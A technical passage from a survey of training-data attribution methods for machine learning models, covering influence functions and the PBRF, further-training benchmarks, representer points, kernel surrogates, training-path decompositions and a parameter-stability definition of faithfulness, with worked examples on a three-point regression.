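The experiments covered models from logistic regression to a small Transformer language model. For each one, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between the outputs of successive models on the training data. The table shows some of the results. Distances can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the outputs have different scales.

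| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
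| Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three parts make up most of the total for every neural network in the table. Linearisation and solver error were largest for the Transformer, where they made up only about 5% of the sum of the five distances. Bae and colleagues call the first three parts gaps rather than errors because they reflect differences in the question being asked about influence.

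Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay, which penalises large parameters, reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Increasing damping can therefore make influence scores agree better with the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from retraining. Deleting larger groups of examples sharply increased the linearisation error.

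Predicted changes in test loss showed the same pattern. For ResNet-20, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.09 with retraining from scratch, 0.02 with continued training and 0.81 with the PBRF. For AlexNet, another image classifier, the corresponding values were −0.16, 0.51 and 0.99. Agreement with the PBRF was weaker for a third network, LeNet, with a rank correlation of only 0.52. All these values are rough because they are based on 20 deletions per model.

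These results establish that influence functions approximate the PBRF well, but not that the PBRF is what a user should want to know. Wei and colleagues object that its unusual objective was designed to be close to influence functions. Bae and colleagues had already argued that most uses don't need exact retraining effects. In a test with random labels on 10% of the training digits, ranking examples by their PBRF influence on their own loss exposed over 80% of the wrong labels within the first 20% of examples inspected. The PBRF is therefore useful for cleaning data, but many other quantities could be too.

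Later researchers largely adopted the definition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the PBRF as the target of influence estimates for language models, and *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) repeated the finding that influence functions match it more closely than they match retraining. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents it as the way to state influence functions without unrealistic assumptions. But since MAGIC, not every attribution method has to accept a poor match with retraining, and the PBRF matters most to people who can't repeat the training run.

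### Further training as the gold standard

Wei and colleagues propose a more ordinary experiment. They train the model a little more in two separate runs from its final parameters, one on the full dataset and one without example zᵢ. The difference between the two models' outputs is the original model's sensitivity to zᵢ. Both runs use the usual training loss, so the procedure needs no Bregman divergence.

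Comparing the two runs corrects for a model that has not converged. If we compared the run without zᵢ with the original model, we would count the effect of extra training as part of the effect of zᵢ, as happened with the line stopped at 1.2. Bae and colleagues had already tried a similar comparison, called two-stage retraining. On the Energy dataset, where a network predicts the energy efficiency of buildings, it raised the correlation with influence estimates to 0.92, from 0.44 for continued training alone.

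The second refinement is averaging. The order in which training visits the examples is random, and Wei and colleagues treat this randomness as a nuisance. Their gold-standard score for an output g is

aᵢ = E[g(after further training without zᵢ) − g(after further training on all the data)]

where E is the average over random orders. Every run starts from the same final model, so the average still describes that model, unlike an average over networks retrained from scratch.

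We can calculate the result for the stopped line by hand. The table uses gradient steps of size 0.1 on all the remaining data, so there is no randomness. The output is the prediction at x = 1.

| Point left out | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | Trained to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | +0.020 | +0.038 | +0.058 | +0.067 |
| B (2, 2) | +0.080 | +0.176 | +0.342 | +0.667 |
| C (1, 3) | −0.180 | −0.262 | −0.317 | −0.333 |

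The scores become the leave-one-out effects from retraining if we train for long enough, because this objective has only one minimum. Before that, the ranking depends on how long we train. C has the largest effect after one step, but B has overtaken it after four. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training to use. The effect may be too small to measure if we train too little, but too much training produces a result that no longer describes the model the user started with.

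### How gradient-based scores approximate it

The standard attribution formulas follow from further training if the parameters move only a little. First, replace the loss with its first-order approximation around the final parameters and add a penalty (λ/2)‖Δ‖² on the size of the change Δ. The best change is −∇J/λ with all the data, and −(∇J − ∇L(zᵢ))/λ without zᵢ. The difference between them is ∇L(zᵢ)/λ. The chain rule turns this into a change in the output:

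∇gᵀ∇L(zᵢ)/λ

This is the gradient-product score, up to a constant factor. In the three-point example, it is proportional to the one-step column, so the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is 1. The similarity falls to 0.92 after four steps and 0.77 at convergence.

A second-order approximation adds the Hessian and leads to an influence function. Wei and colleagues derive it without assuming that the objective is convex or that training has converged. For a small reweighting, the parameters move in proportion to

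(H + λI)⁻¹(∇L(zᵢ) + ∇²L(zᵢ)Δ)

where I is the identity matrix and Δ is now the estimated effect of further training on the full dataset. The usual formula leaves out the term with Δ, which is zero only at convergence. At the slope of 1.2, with no damping, the usual formula gives +0.033, +0.133 and −0.300 for A, B and C. Including the extra term gives +0.056, +0.222 and −0.278, exactly the influence scores of the fully trained line. Existing methods don't use this term, and Wei and colleagues suggest it as a starting point for better ones.

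### How close the approximations come

Wei and colleagues tested eight methods against further training on six datasets. Four were tables of data, for which they used small networks. The other two were CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-9 image classifier, and SST-2, a collection of film-review phrases, with the language model BERT. They left out one training example at a time, covering 100 examples for each table and 50 for each of the other datasets. They repeated every run with 100 random orders, for a total of 10,000 short training runs per table and 5,000 for each of the other datasets. They judged each method by the cosine similarity between its scores and the further-training scores.

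Gradient products were among the best methods after a little further training, but their similarity fell as training continued. DataInf, an influence-function method, behaved almost identically. It inverts a separate matrix for each training example and averages the inverses, which takes much less computation than inverting the average. Its scores typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with gradient products, so its intended second-order correction had little effect.

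Two standard solvers for the inverse Hessian, conjugate gradient and LiSSA, gave steadier results. Their similarity stayed level or rose with more training, but it never reached the peak of the gradient products. Replacing the Gauss-Newton Hessian with the true Hessian made LiSSA consistently worse. Similarity also rose with damping, so the chosen value of 0.01 may have limited these methods. EK-FAC was mostly worse than LiSSA on the smaller problems and as good or better on the larger ones.

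TRAK approximated further training poorly on every dataset, but Wei and colleagues had to run it without its usual averaging over several networks. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how well TRAK works as designed.

Similarities were much lower for CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than for the tabular datasets. On SST-2, almost all the further-training scores were close to zero, with one or two exceptions for each test phrase. Agreement was already weak for BERT, the largest model tested, so the results may not apply to large language models. Averaging over more random orders raised the similarity in every case, which suggests that the gradient methods estimate an average response better than the response in any one run.

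The same gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with leave-one-out retraining from scratch on the two regression datasets where Wei and colleagues made that comparison. So a method can measure local sensitivity well but fail to predict the effects of retraining, even with the same network and data.

### Present sensitivity and historical cause

Many people who ask for training-data attribution want to know where a behaviour came from. Further training can't show this, because its result depends only on the final parameters, the data and the way training continues. If someone had typed in a slope of 1.2 without fitting anything, every score in the table above would be the same, even though A, B and C would have contributed nothing to the model.

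Training can also erase the signs of an example's contribution. Suppose a two-class classifier starts out giving an example's correct label a probability of 0.5 and ends up giving it 0.999. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the classifier's raw score shrinks in size from 0.5 to 0.001. The model may have learned a lot from the example early on, but the example's gradient-product score is now tiny. Leaving the example out of further training may also change little, since the model has already learned from it and further training may not undo that. Wei and colleagues list this problem, saturation, as a limitation and report that a reviewer raised it.

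They also accept the broader objection. With only the final model, they see no way to "go back in time", as they write in their slides, and measure what each example contributed.

They instead ask a question that this user can answer by experiment, and they describe sensitivity as a localised notion of contribution. Users who have checkpoints or the training algorithm should use methods that take advantage of them.

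This answer is sound as long as readers interpret the scores in their narrower sense, which is easy to forget. In the SST-2 experiment, the same two training phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", had the most influence on almost every test phrase. Wei and colleagues infer that, of the 50 training phrases, these were the most important for BERT to learn in order to classify sentiment well. But the experiment measured what happens when an already trained BERT continues training without them, so it doesn't show how BERT first learned to classify sentiment.

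### What a user can conclude

If a method closely matches further training for a given model, we can use its scores to predict that continuing to train the model without a high-scoring example would change the output more than continuing without a low-scoring one. This can help someone decide which examples to correct or drop before another round of fine-tuning. Further-training scores can also help find labeling errors. When Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the examples they tested, the scores separated flipped from unflipped examples almost perfectly on SST-2, with an area under the curve of 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. On Folktables, a census dataset, it was only 0.627.

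The prediction holds for roughly the amount of further training used in the test, and it concerns relative effects, since cosine similarity, like rank correlation, ignores scale. The main experiments also subtracted the average effect of all the left-out examples, because subtracting the full-data run left a shifting bias on some datasets. A score of zero therefore means an average effect, not necessarily no effect.

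A high score is not evidence that the model would lack the behaviour if the example had never been in the training data. It is not even evidence that the example was in the data, since anyone can compute a gradient product for text the model has never seen. A low score doesn't rule out that the example caused the behaviour, because its effect may have saturated. The experiments left out one example at a time, so they don't validate adding up scores to predict the effect of removing a group.

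Checking any of this for a new model also requires its training data. A user who has only the parameters has no training examples to score and can't run the further-training test.

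## Faithfulness as rebuilding the model's output from training examples

On the reconstruction view, a faithful explanation divides the model's output among the training examples so that their shares add up to it, exactly or nearly. Anyone with the model and the shares can check the sum for any input without retraining, and a large remainder means the explanation is incomplete. Scores that predict the results of retraining or measure sensitivity instead describe how the output would change.

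The view is most convincing for kernel machines, which compute each output as a kernel-weighted sum over training examples, so a list of the terms describes the entire calculation. A neural network doesn't access its training data when it makes a prediction, so researchers first have to show that its output can be written as such a sum.

### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed this for networks with a penalty on large weights in the last layer. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of features h(x), and the last layer multiplies these by a weight matrix W, so the output is f(x) = Wh(x). In a classifier, these outputs are the raw scores for each class. Suppose training minimises

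L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ) + (λ/2)‖W‖²

where λ > 0 now sets the strength of the penalty. Let ℓᵢ′ be the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the model's output. By the chain rule, the example contributes ℓᵢ′h(xᵢ)ᵀ to the gradient for W. Wherever the whole gradient is zero,

ℓ₁′h(x₁)ᵀ + … + ℓₙ′h(xₙ)ᵀ + λW = 0

Solving for W and multiplying by h(x) gives

f(x) = α₁h(x₁)ᵀh(x) + … + αₙh(xₙ)ᵀh(x), with αᵢ = −ℓᵢ′/λ

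Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value. They average the losses and leave out the ½, so their formula has 2λn in place of λ. The result holds at any point with zero gradient, even if it isn't a minimum, and for any number of earlier layers. A training example has a large representer value for a class if the model fits the example imperfectly and the example's features resemble those of the test input. Positive values, called excitatory, raise the score for the class, and negative values, called inhibitory, lower it.

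For the three-point line, the feature is x and the penalty changes the slope to 8/(6 + λ). The table shows the representer values at x = 1, where the prediction equals the slope.

| Penalty λ | Prediction | A (1, 1) | B (2, 2) | C (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | −0.63 | −2.50 | 4.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | −3.11 | −12.46 | 16.89 |

The values in each row add up to that row's prediction. With λ = 2, the line passes through A and B, so C receives all the credit. As λ shrinks, the line's slope approaches the original 4/3, but the values grow without limit because they come from dividing the errors on the three points by λ, and those errors don't shrink to zero.

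Many existing models were trained without such a penalty. For these, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with a penalty, using the original model's outputs as targets instead of the labels. In the three-point example, the values then approach about 0.22, 0.89 and 0.22 as λ shrinks, instead of growing without bound. But A and C receive the same value despite their different labels, because both have x = 1 and the refit doesn't use the labels.

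On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-16 image classifier and λ = 0.001, the procedure took less than a minute. The correlation between the rebuilt and actual class probabilities was almost 1 on both training and test images. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly reflects agreement on confident predictions.

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* uses representer values to investigate a network that misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples. Some of these images showed antelopes next to larger animals and had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant". Such labels would teach the network to ignore a small antelope.

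### Explaining the original model instead of a refitted one

*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) objects that these values explain the refitted model, which may differ from the one the user asked about. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer point selection could count as an intrinsic method, meaning one that depends on a particular model design, because it needs a regularised last layer.

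The strength of the penalty also affects which examples a user sees. Sui and colleagues explained one CIFAR-10 test image with four penalties between 0.00001 and 0.1. The top three training images for the weakest penalty were not in the top three for any other penalty. When they fixed the penalty and explained four different test images with the same predicted class, all four had the same top three in the same order.

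This repetition follows from the formula for a representer value, which multiplies the training example's loss gradient by the test input's features. Test images in the same class tend to have similar features, so the training gradients largely determine the ranking. The antelope case may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. The four inhibitory images could have caused the 12 errors, or they could be inhibitory for every antelope. Comparing the lists for correctly classified antelopes would help show which is true.

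Sui and colleagues avoid the refit with a method they call local Jacobian expansion. It works in three steps.

1. Take one gradient step uphill from the trained last layer W to get nearby weights V with a slightly higher loss.
2. Expand the gradient around V. Since the total gradient at W is close to zero, W ≈ V − H⁻¹(∇L(z₁, V) + … + ∇L(zₙ, V)), where H is the Hessian for the last layer at V.
3. Multiply by the test features and divide the result among the examples. Example i receives (V/n − H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, V))h(x).

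The shares now add up to the original model's output, apart from the error of the expansion. The top three examples for a CIFAR-10 image stayed the same across four step sizes, the largest 20 times the smallest. Different images from the same class also received different examples. In a test of finding deliberately wrong labels, the method found about 60 more than the original representer values did.

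With a nearby slope of 1.2, the three-point shares at x = 1 are 0.37 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.70 for C. They add up to exactly 4/3, but each share includes 0.4, a third of the nearby prediction of 1.2, so nine-tenths of the output is divided equally regardless of what each example did. The rest of each share is the example's influence score at 1.2 with its sign reversed. Sui and colleagues note the close similarity to influence functions.

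We can make any attribution method's scores, even arbitrary ones, add up to the model's output by subtracting their total from the output and adding an equal share of the difference to each example's score. This doesn't change how the scores rank the examples.

### A kernel machine for the whole network

Representer values and local Jacobian expansion both treat the features as given and attribute only the last layer. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead build a kernel from all the parameters. If the parameters change only a little, a network behaves like a linear model whose features are the gradients of its outputs. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner products of these gradients. TracIn uses gradients of the loss instead, so it needs a label for the test input, which the neural tangent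 kernel doesn't.

The full kernel has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of classes, which takes too much memory. Engel and colleagues therefore use a trace version, which adds up the inner products for matching classes and divides by the lengths of the gradients. They then fit a simple classifier with this kernel to the network's own training set. Its raw score for class c is

w₁K(x₁, x) + … + wₙK(xₙ, x) + b

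where the weights w and the constant b are specific to the class. Training example i receives the share wᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b/n, so the constant is again divided equally.

These shares add up exactly to the output of the new classifier, called a surrogate. Whether they explain the network depends on how closely the surrogate's output matches the network's. Engel and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. They record the probability each model gives to the correct class of every test input, then check whether the two models rank each pair of inputs in the same order. A τ of 1 means the models agree on every pair, and a τ of 0.7 means the models agree on about 85% of pairs.

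Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. The choice of kernel made a large difference in the two cases below, an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a language model that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

| Kernel | τ for ResNet-18 | τ for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Trace tangent kernel | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| Same kernel, without dividing by gradient lengths | 0.658 | 0.5 |
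| Features from several layers | 0.768 | 0.65 |
| Features from the last layer | 0.630 | 0.52 |

All of these surrogates came within 0.6 percentage points of the network's test accuracy. Accuracy is a poor test of reconstruction, though, because two models can be right equally often but on different inputs. Engel and colleagues also criticise the Pearson correlation that Yeh and colleagues used, because it can lead researchers to mistake covariance for faithfulness.

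Rank correlation can miss large differences too. In one experiment, a tenth of the training images had a yellow square and a changed label, so the network learned to give that label to any image with the square. On test images with the square, the surrogate built from last-layer features had a τ of 0.45, although its accuracy was 81 points below the network's. The trace tangent kernel's surrogate had a τ of 0.57 and almost exactly the same accuracy as the network.

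Even a τ of 1 would show only that the two models rank the inputs identically. Converting the surrogate's probabilities into the network's would still require fitting a curve, and the shares add up before that conversion.

Engel and colleagues also found that the top examples in their explanations accounted for little of the total, most of which was spread in small shares over many training images. They conclude that showing only the top images can mislead people, so a short list of examples may not be faithful even if the full sum is.

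### Adding up the training steps

A network's final output is its output before training plus all the changes that training made to it. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to decompose the output exactly, without a surrogate. During one step, the output changes by the parameter update multiplied by the output's average gradient along the straight line between the old and new parameters. The update is a combination of the training examples' loss gradients, so the change can be divided among the examples.

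Earlier versions of this idea covered plain gradient descent. Eichin and colleagues extend it to AdamW, a widely used optimiser that continues to apply gradients from earlier batches and rescales the update for each parameter. The result is

final output = initial output + contributions of all examples at all steps + effect of weight decay

The initial output and the effect of weight decay are not attributed to any training example. The formula is exact, but the average gradients must be approximated numerically. With 100 points along each step, the decomposition reproduced every decision of two image classifiers and a small Transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. With ten points, it reproduced only 75% of the Transformer's decisions.

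Storing a score for every example, parameter and step takes an enormous amount of memory. For EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues used 37 checkpoints and attributed changes in the loss to groups of layers instead of individual training examples.

They don't claim that the scores are causal. In tests on small image classifiers, the scores predicted the effects of changing the training data about as well as TracIn and slightly worse than TRAK, and none of the methods did well. An exact record of training doesn't show what would have happened without a particular example, because removing it would also change the gradients of the other examples at later steps.

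The recorded contributions can also change when the model doesn't. Suppose we fit the three-point line by gradient descent on all the data, starting at zero with a step size of 0.1. After ten steps, the prediction at x = 1 is 1.333, with contributions of −0.11 from A, −0.44 from B and 1.89 from C. After 100 steps, the prediction is still 1.333, but the contributions are −3.11, −12.44 and 16.89. The contributions keep growing because each additional step adds a negative amount for A and B and a positive amount for C, even though these amounts cancel out in the prediction.

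### Many weightings, one output

All the weightings below rebuild the prediction of 4/3 at x = 1, apart from rounding.

| Method | A (1, 1) | B (2, 2) | C (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel sum from the least-squares formula | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Representer values, refitted to the model's outputs | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Local Jacobian expansion from a slope of 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Training path, 10 steps | −0.11 | −0.44 | 1.89 |
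| Training path, 100 steps | −3.11 | −12.44 | 16.89 |
| Equal shares | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

B comes first in two rows and C in three. The shares of A and B are positive in some rows and negative in others. Every row passes the sum test, so we can't use that test to decide which row is right.

Testing more inputs doesn't single out one set of weights either. With the kernel xᵢx, the line's output is x(α_A + 2α_B + α_C), so any weights with α_A + 2α_B + α_C = 4/3 give the correct prediction for every x. For example, we could put a weight of 4/3 on A alone or 2/3 on B alone. In general, we can add numbers v₁, …, vₙ to the weights without changing any output if v₁K(x₁, x) + … + vₙK(xₙ, x) = 0 for all x. If a last layer has 500 features and the training set has 50,000 examples, there are at least 49,500 independent ways to do this.

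The weights are unique if the gradients of the training outputs are linearly independent. Sun and Valaee (2026) make this assumption for the neural tangent kernel in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*. Linear independence requires at least as many parameters as the number of training examples times the number of outputs, which large networks can satisfy but the three-point line can't. Even then, the weights are unique only for that kernel. For ResNet-18, the trace tangent kernel and the kernel based on several layers had nearly the same τ, but Engel and colleagues found that they favoured different images. The first responded more to similar concepts and the second to similar background pixels, although the choice of layers may have caused this difference.

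Sun and Valaee use the weights to calculate influence functions. They solve for how a deletion changes every example's weight, rather than how it changes every parameter. This is faster when the model has many more parameters than the data has examples and outputs. Their result also explains why an example's share differs from its leave-one-out effect. Deleting an example sets its weight to zero and also changes the other examples' weights.

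For example, in the three-point line with a penalty of λ = 2, C has a share of 1.00 and the prediction is 1.00. Without C, the prediction falls only to 0.71, because the shares of A and B rise from zero to 0.14 and 0.57. Subtracting C's share from the original prediction would have given zero.

The calculation applies only to models that behave almost linearly throughout training. Sun and Valaee kept their networks close to linear by strongly penalizing movement away from the initial parameters, but this also lowered test accuracy.

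There are several principled ways to choose among the weightings. The penalty in Yeh and colleagues' formula determines one set of weights, and the actual history of training determines another. But the choice of method needs its own justification, because getting the sum right isn't a reason to prefer one method over another. A correct sum is also unnecessary for predicting the results of retraining. The influence scores of the three points add up to zero, yet they ranked the retrained subsets better than the kernel contributions did.

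### HD-Explain and the search for the original image

HD-Explain uses a kernel to find similar training examples but doesn't try to rebuild the output. Sarvmaili and colleagues base it on the Stein discrepancy, a measure of how poorly a probability distribution fits a set of data. Calculating the discrepancy requires knowing how a data point's log-probability changes as the point changes. For a classifier, they form a vector s(a) from the log-probabilities of all the classes and the gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to the input. Here a is an image together with its label, and for a test image the label is the predicted class.

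Starting with an ordinary similarity function k(a, b), the Stein kernel adds four terms.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| trace(∇ₐ∇ᵦk(a, b)) | Similarity of the raw data points |
| k(a, b) s(a)ᵀs(b) | Similarity of the model's responses, multiplied by raw similarity |
| ∇ₐk(a, b)ᵀs(b) | Alignment between the model's response at b and the change in similarity as a moves |
| ∇ᵦk(a, b)ᵀs(a) | The same alignment with a and b exchanged |

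Here ∇ₐ and ∇ᵦ are gradients with respect to the two data points. Only s depends on the trained model, so the first term stays the same when the parameters change.

Sarvmaili and colleagues tested whether HD-Explain could retrieve a training image when given a slightly noisy copy of it as a test image. They made 30 noisy copies of each training image, for a total of more than 300,000 runs. HD-Explain retrieved the original over 80% of the time, compared with at most 10% for influence functions, TracIn and representer points.

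The comparison isn't entirely even, because Sarvmaili and colleagues limited influence functions and TracIn to the last layer to save computation, and representer points use only that layer by design. However, a version of HD-Explain that uses last-layer features also exceeded 80%, so this restriction alone doesn't explain the gap. The other methods often returned the same examples for many test images, which is consistent with Sui and colleagues' complaint about representer points.

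Finding the original shows that HD-Explain can tell individual images apart within a class, but not that the model relied on the original. With so little noise, we'd expect a search for the nearest image by pixels, which doesn't use the model, to succeed as well. When Sarvmaili and colleagues flipped the images horizontally, which destroys the pixel match, HD-Explain's hit rate fell, while the methods based on last-layer features were less affected. They also report that HD-Explain's top examples shared colours, object positions and backgrounds with the test image.

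With a linear similarity function, the first term is constant and can't favour any image, but HD-Explain still outperformed the other methods. This is good evidence that the model's gradients help to identify the original. But two nearly identical images have nearly identical gradients in any smooth network, even one with random parameters, so this result also doesn't show what the network learned from the image.

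The network might also classify the noisy image correctly if the original had never been in the training set, since it could have learned the same thing from thousands of similar images. Only retraining or further training would test this. In another experiment, Sarvmaili and colleagues flipped the labels of 100 training images and searched for them. The full version of HD-Explain found few, although its last-layer version did well. A method's ability to recognise an image is therefore a poor predictor of its ability to find examples that harm the model.

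### Replacing the network's classifier

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, avoid the choice between weightings by changing the model that makes the prediction. They train a language model as usual, then feed the features from the layer before its output to a simple classifier, and call the combination a wrapper box. One version finds the k training examples with the most similar features and predicts their most common label. Another uses a decision tree to sort the input into a group of training examples and predicts that group's most common label. In both versions, the examples whose labels are counted are an exact explanation of the vote.

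Su and colleagues state that the examples explain the wrapper box, "not the original neural model", and that the two often make different predictions. They tested three language models on detecting toxic language and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The wrapper box's accuracy and related measures differed significantly from the original model's in 12% to 27% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and in some of these the wrapper box performed better.

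For the three-point data, a model that averages the labels of the three nearest points always predicts 2. Showing A, B and C with equal weights explains this prediction exactly, but not why the fitted line predicts 4/3. The explanation is useful only if people also use the replacement model to make their decisions. Representer points and kernel surrogates have the same problem when the refitted model differs from the original, but wrapper boxes make the replacement explicit.

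An exact explanation can be too long for a person to read. If a wrapper box predicts from 100 examples but shows only five, the list doesn't account for the whole vote, and the majority label among the five may differ from the prediction. Su and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity. Predicting from only five examples would make the short list exact, but it could lower accuracy.

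The reconstruction is also exact only for the last step. The language model learned its features from the whole training set, and those features determine which examples count as similar, so an example outside the displayed group may have influenced which examples are in it. With a decision tree, examples in other groups also helped set the sorting rules. We can therefore calculate exactly what happens when a displayed example is removed from the vote, but removing it from the data and retraining the language model could change the features, the group and the prediction.

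## Faithfulness as bounded change under small parameter perturbations

The reconstruction test compares an explanation with a single model, while the stability view compares the explanations of two models that are almost the same. Suppose a developer saves a second copy of a network with every parameter rounded to fewer digits, and the two copies make nearly identical predictions. If an attribution method credits quite different sets of training examples for the two copies, the difference comes from the rounding, and the developer learns little from it about how either copy works.

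To make this exact, write τᵢ(θ) for the score of training example i when the model has parameters θ. The scores have parameter stability at θ, with constant L and radius δ, if

|τᵢ(θ′) − τᵢ(θ)| ≤ L‖θ′ − θ‖ for every example i and every θ′ within distance δ of θ.

With the training data, test input and scoring formula fixed, no entry of the score vector may change by more than L times the distance the parameters move. From here on, L alone denotes this constant, while L(z, θ) still denotes the loss. If we instead measure the change by the Euclidean distance between the two score vectors, the bound grows by a factor of at most √n, which is about 224 for 50,000 examples.

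### Why similar models should have similar explanations

An explanation should describe how a model reached its output. In a smooth network, a small enough change in the parameters changes every intermediate calculation only slightly, so an accurate explanation should also change only slightly. If the explanation changes a lot, the cause must be something other than the model's calculation, such as a near-tie between two scores or a division by a number close to zero.

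Bounded change also matters in practice because the model an auditor examines often differs slightly from the one in use. Companies round parameters to save memory, and they may train a model for a few more steps after the audit. An auditor who knows L and δ can calculate how much the scores could have changed without recomputing them.

Testing stability also takes little compute. Park and colleagues trained 500 networks to measure retraining accuracy on one dataset, but anyone with the model and its training examples can test stability by slightly perturbing the parameters and recomputing the scores. Random perturbations may miss the worst direction, whereas a proof covers every direction in which the parameters could move.

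The constant L also lets us assess degrees of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg advise. But L depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies L by ten without making the explanation less stable, so we can use L to compare two methods only when their scores are on a common scale.

Two training runs with different seeds usually end far apart in parameter space, so a bound that holds only within δ doesn't cover the disagreements between runs that K and Søgaard measured. Stability may also not be enough for faithfulness. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which traces the behaviour of models for tabular data to their synthetic pretraining tasks, reports that attribution stability and influence under retraining are related but distinct.

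### A criterion from work on input features

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, apply a related criterion to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. They treat sensitivity to the parameters as a necessary condition for faithfulness. Replacing a whole layer with random numbers must change the map, because a method that ignores a layer can't describe what the layer does. They count two maps as different if their structural similarity index is below 0.99, where 1 means identical. A method can meet this requirement and still be stable under small parameter changes, since replacing a layer is a large change.

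Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use a related principle from Jacovi and Goldberg, that a method is unfaithful if it interprets similar inputs and outputs differently. They treated translations as similar inputs and compared a multilingual model's word scores for English sentences with its scores for the same sentences in four other languages. For one gradient method, the average rank correlation was 0.72 when they combined each word's numbers by taking the length of the vector they form, but only 0.06 when they took the mean. The way a method combines these numbers can therefore determine whether its explanations are stable. A faithfulness test by Ding and Koehn (2021), which Zaman and Belinkov also describe, comes closer to testing parameter stability because it compares a model's scores with those of a distilled version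 trained to imitate it.

The mathematical form of the definition above comes from the same field. According to *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a local Lipschitz condition in which both the constant and the radius depend on the starting point. They vary the input, whereas the definition varies the parameters.

Papers on example-based explanations don't appear to define faithfulness as bounded change under small parameter perturbations. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties of explanations, finds that definitions of faithfulness for feature scores and example-based explanations vary, but most measure how the output changes when someone perturbs the input.

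Sarvmaili and colleagues describe HD-Explain as faithful, but neither their preprint nor the version published at ICLR 2025 has a theorem that bounds how the scores change with the parameters. In the preprint, they promise "explanations faithful to the original trained model". The published version has a section on why the method is faithful, where they interpret the four terms of the Stein kernel one by one and offer a conjecture about the last two. They seem to use "faithful" to mean that HD-Explain works directly on the pre-trained model. In an appendix to the published version, they contrast it with methods that retrain the model or rely on aggressive approximations, which they call unfaithful to the pre-trained model.

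Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, bound how much attributions can change when the model changes, but they measure the distance between two models by their predictions. They show that methods that score a feature by removing it give the same scores for two models with the same output on every possible input.

The distance between two models' predictions can't bound the change in gradient-based training-data attribution scores. Take the model f(x) = abx, with parameters a and b. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f(x) = x. The gradient of the output with respect to the parameters is (bx, ax), so the inner product of the gradients at inputs x and x′ is (a² + b²)xx′. This score is 2xx′ for the first setting and 100.01xx′ for the second, about fifty times as large. The two settings are about 9 apart in parameter space, so a bound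 based on parameter distance can allow for the difference.

### Bounding the gradient-product score

Let gᵢ(θ) be the gradient of the loss on training example i, t(θ) the gradient of the loss on the test example, and d the distance ‖θ′ − θ‖. The gradient-product score is τᵢ(θ) = t(θ)ᵀgᵢ(θ). The bound assumes that no gradient is longer than G and that every loss is β-smooth, but these conditions need to hold only for parameters within δ of θ.

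1. Add and subtract t(θ)ᵀgᵢ(θ′), which needs no assumption. The change in the score is then [t(θ′) − t(θ)]ᵀgᵢ(θ′) + t(θ)ᵀ[gᵢ(θ′) − gᵢ(θ)].
2. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The change is therefore at most ‖t(θ′) − t(θ)‖ ‖gᵢ(θ′)‖ + ‖t(θ)‖ ‖gᵢ(θ′) − gᵢ(θ)‖.
3. By smoothness, each of the two differences has length at most βd.
4. By the limit on gradient length, the other two factors are at most G.

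The total is at most βd·G + G·βd, so

L = 2Gβ.

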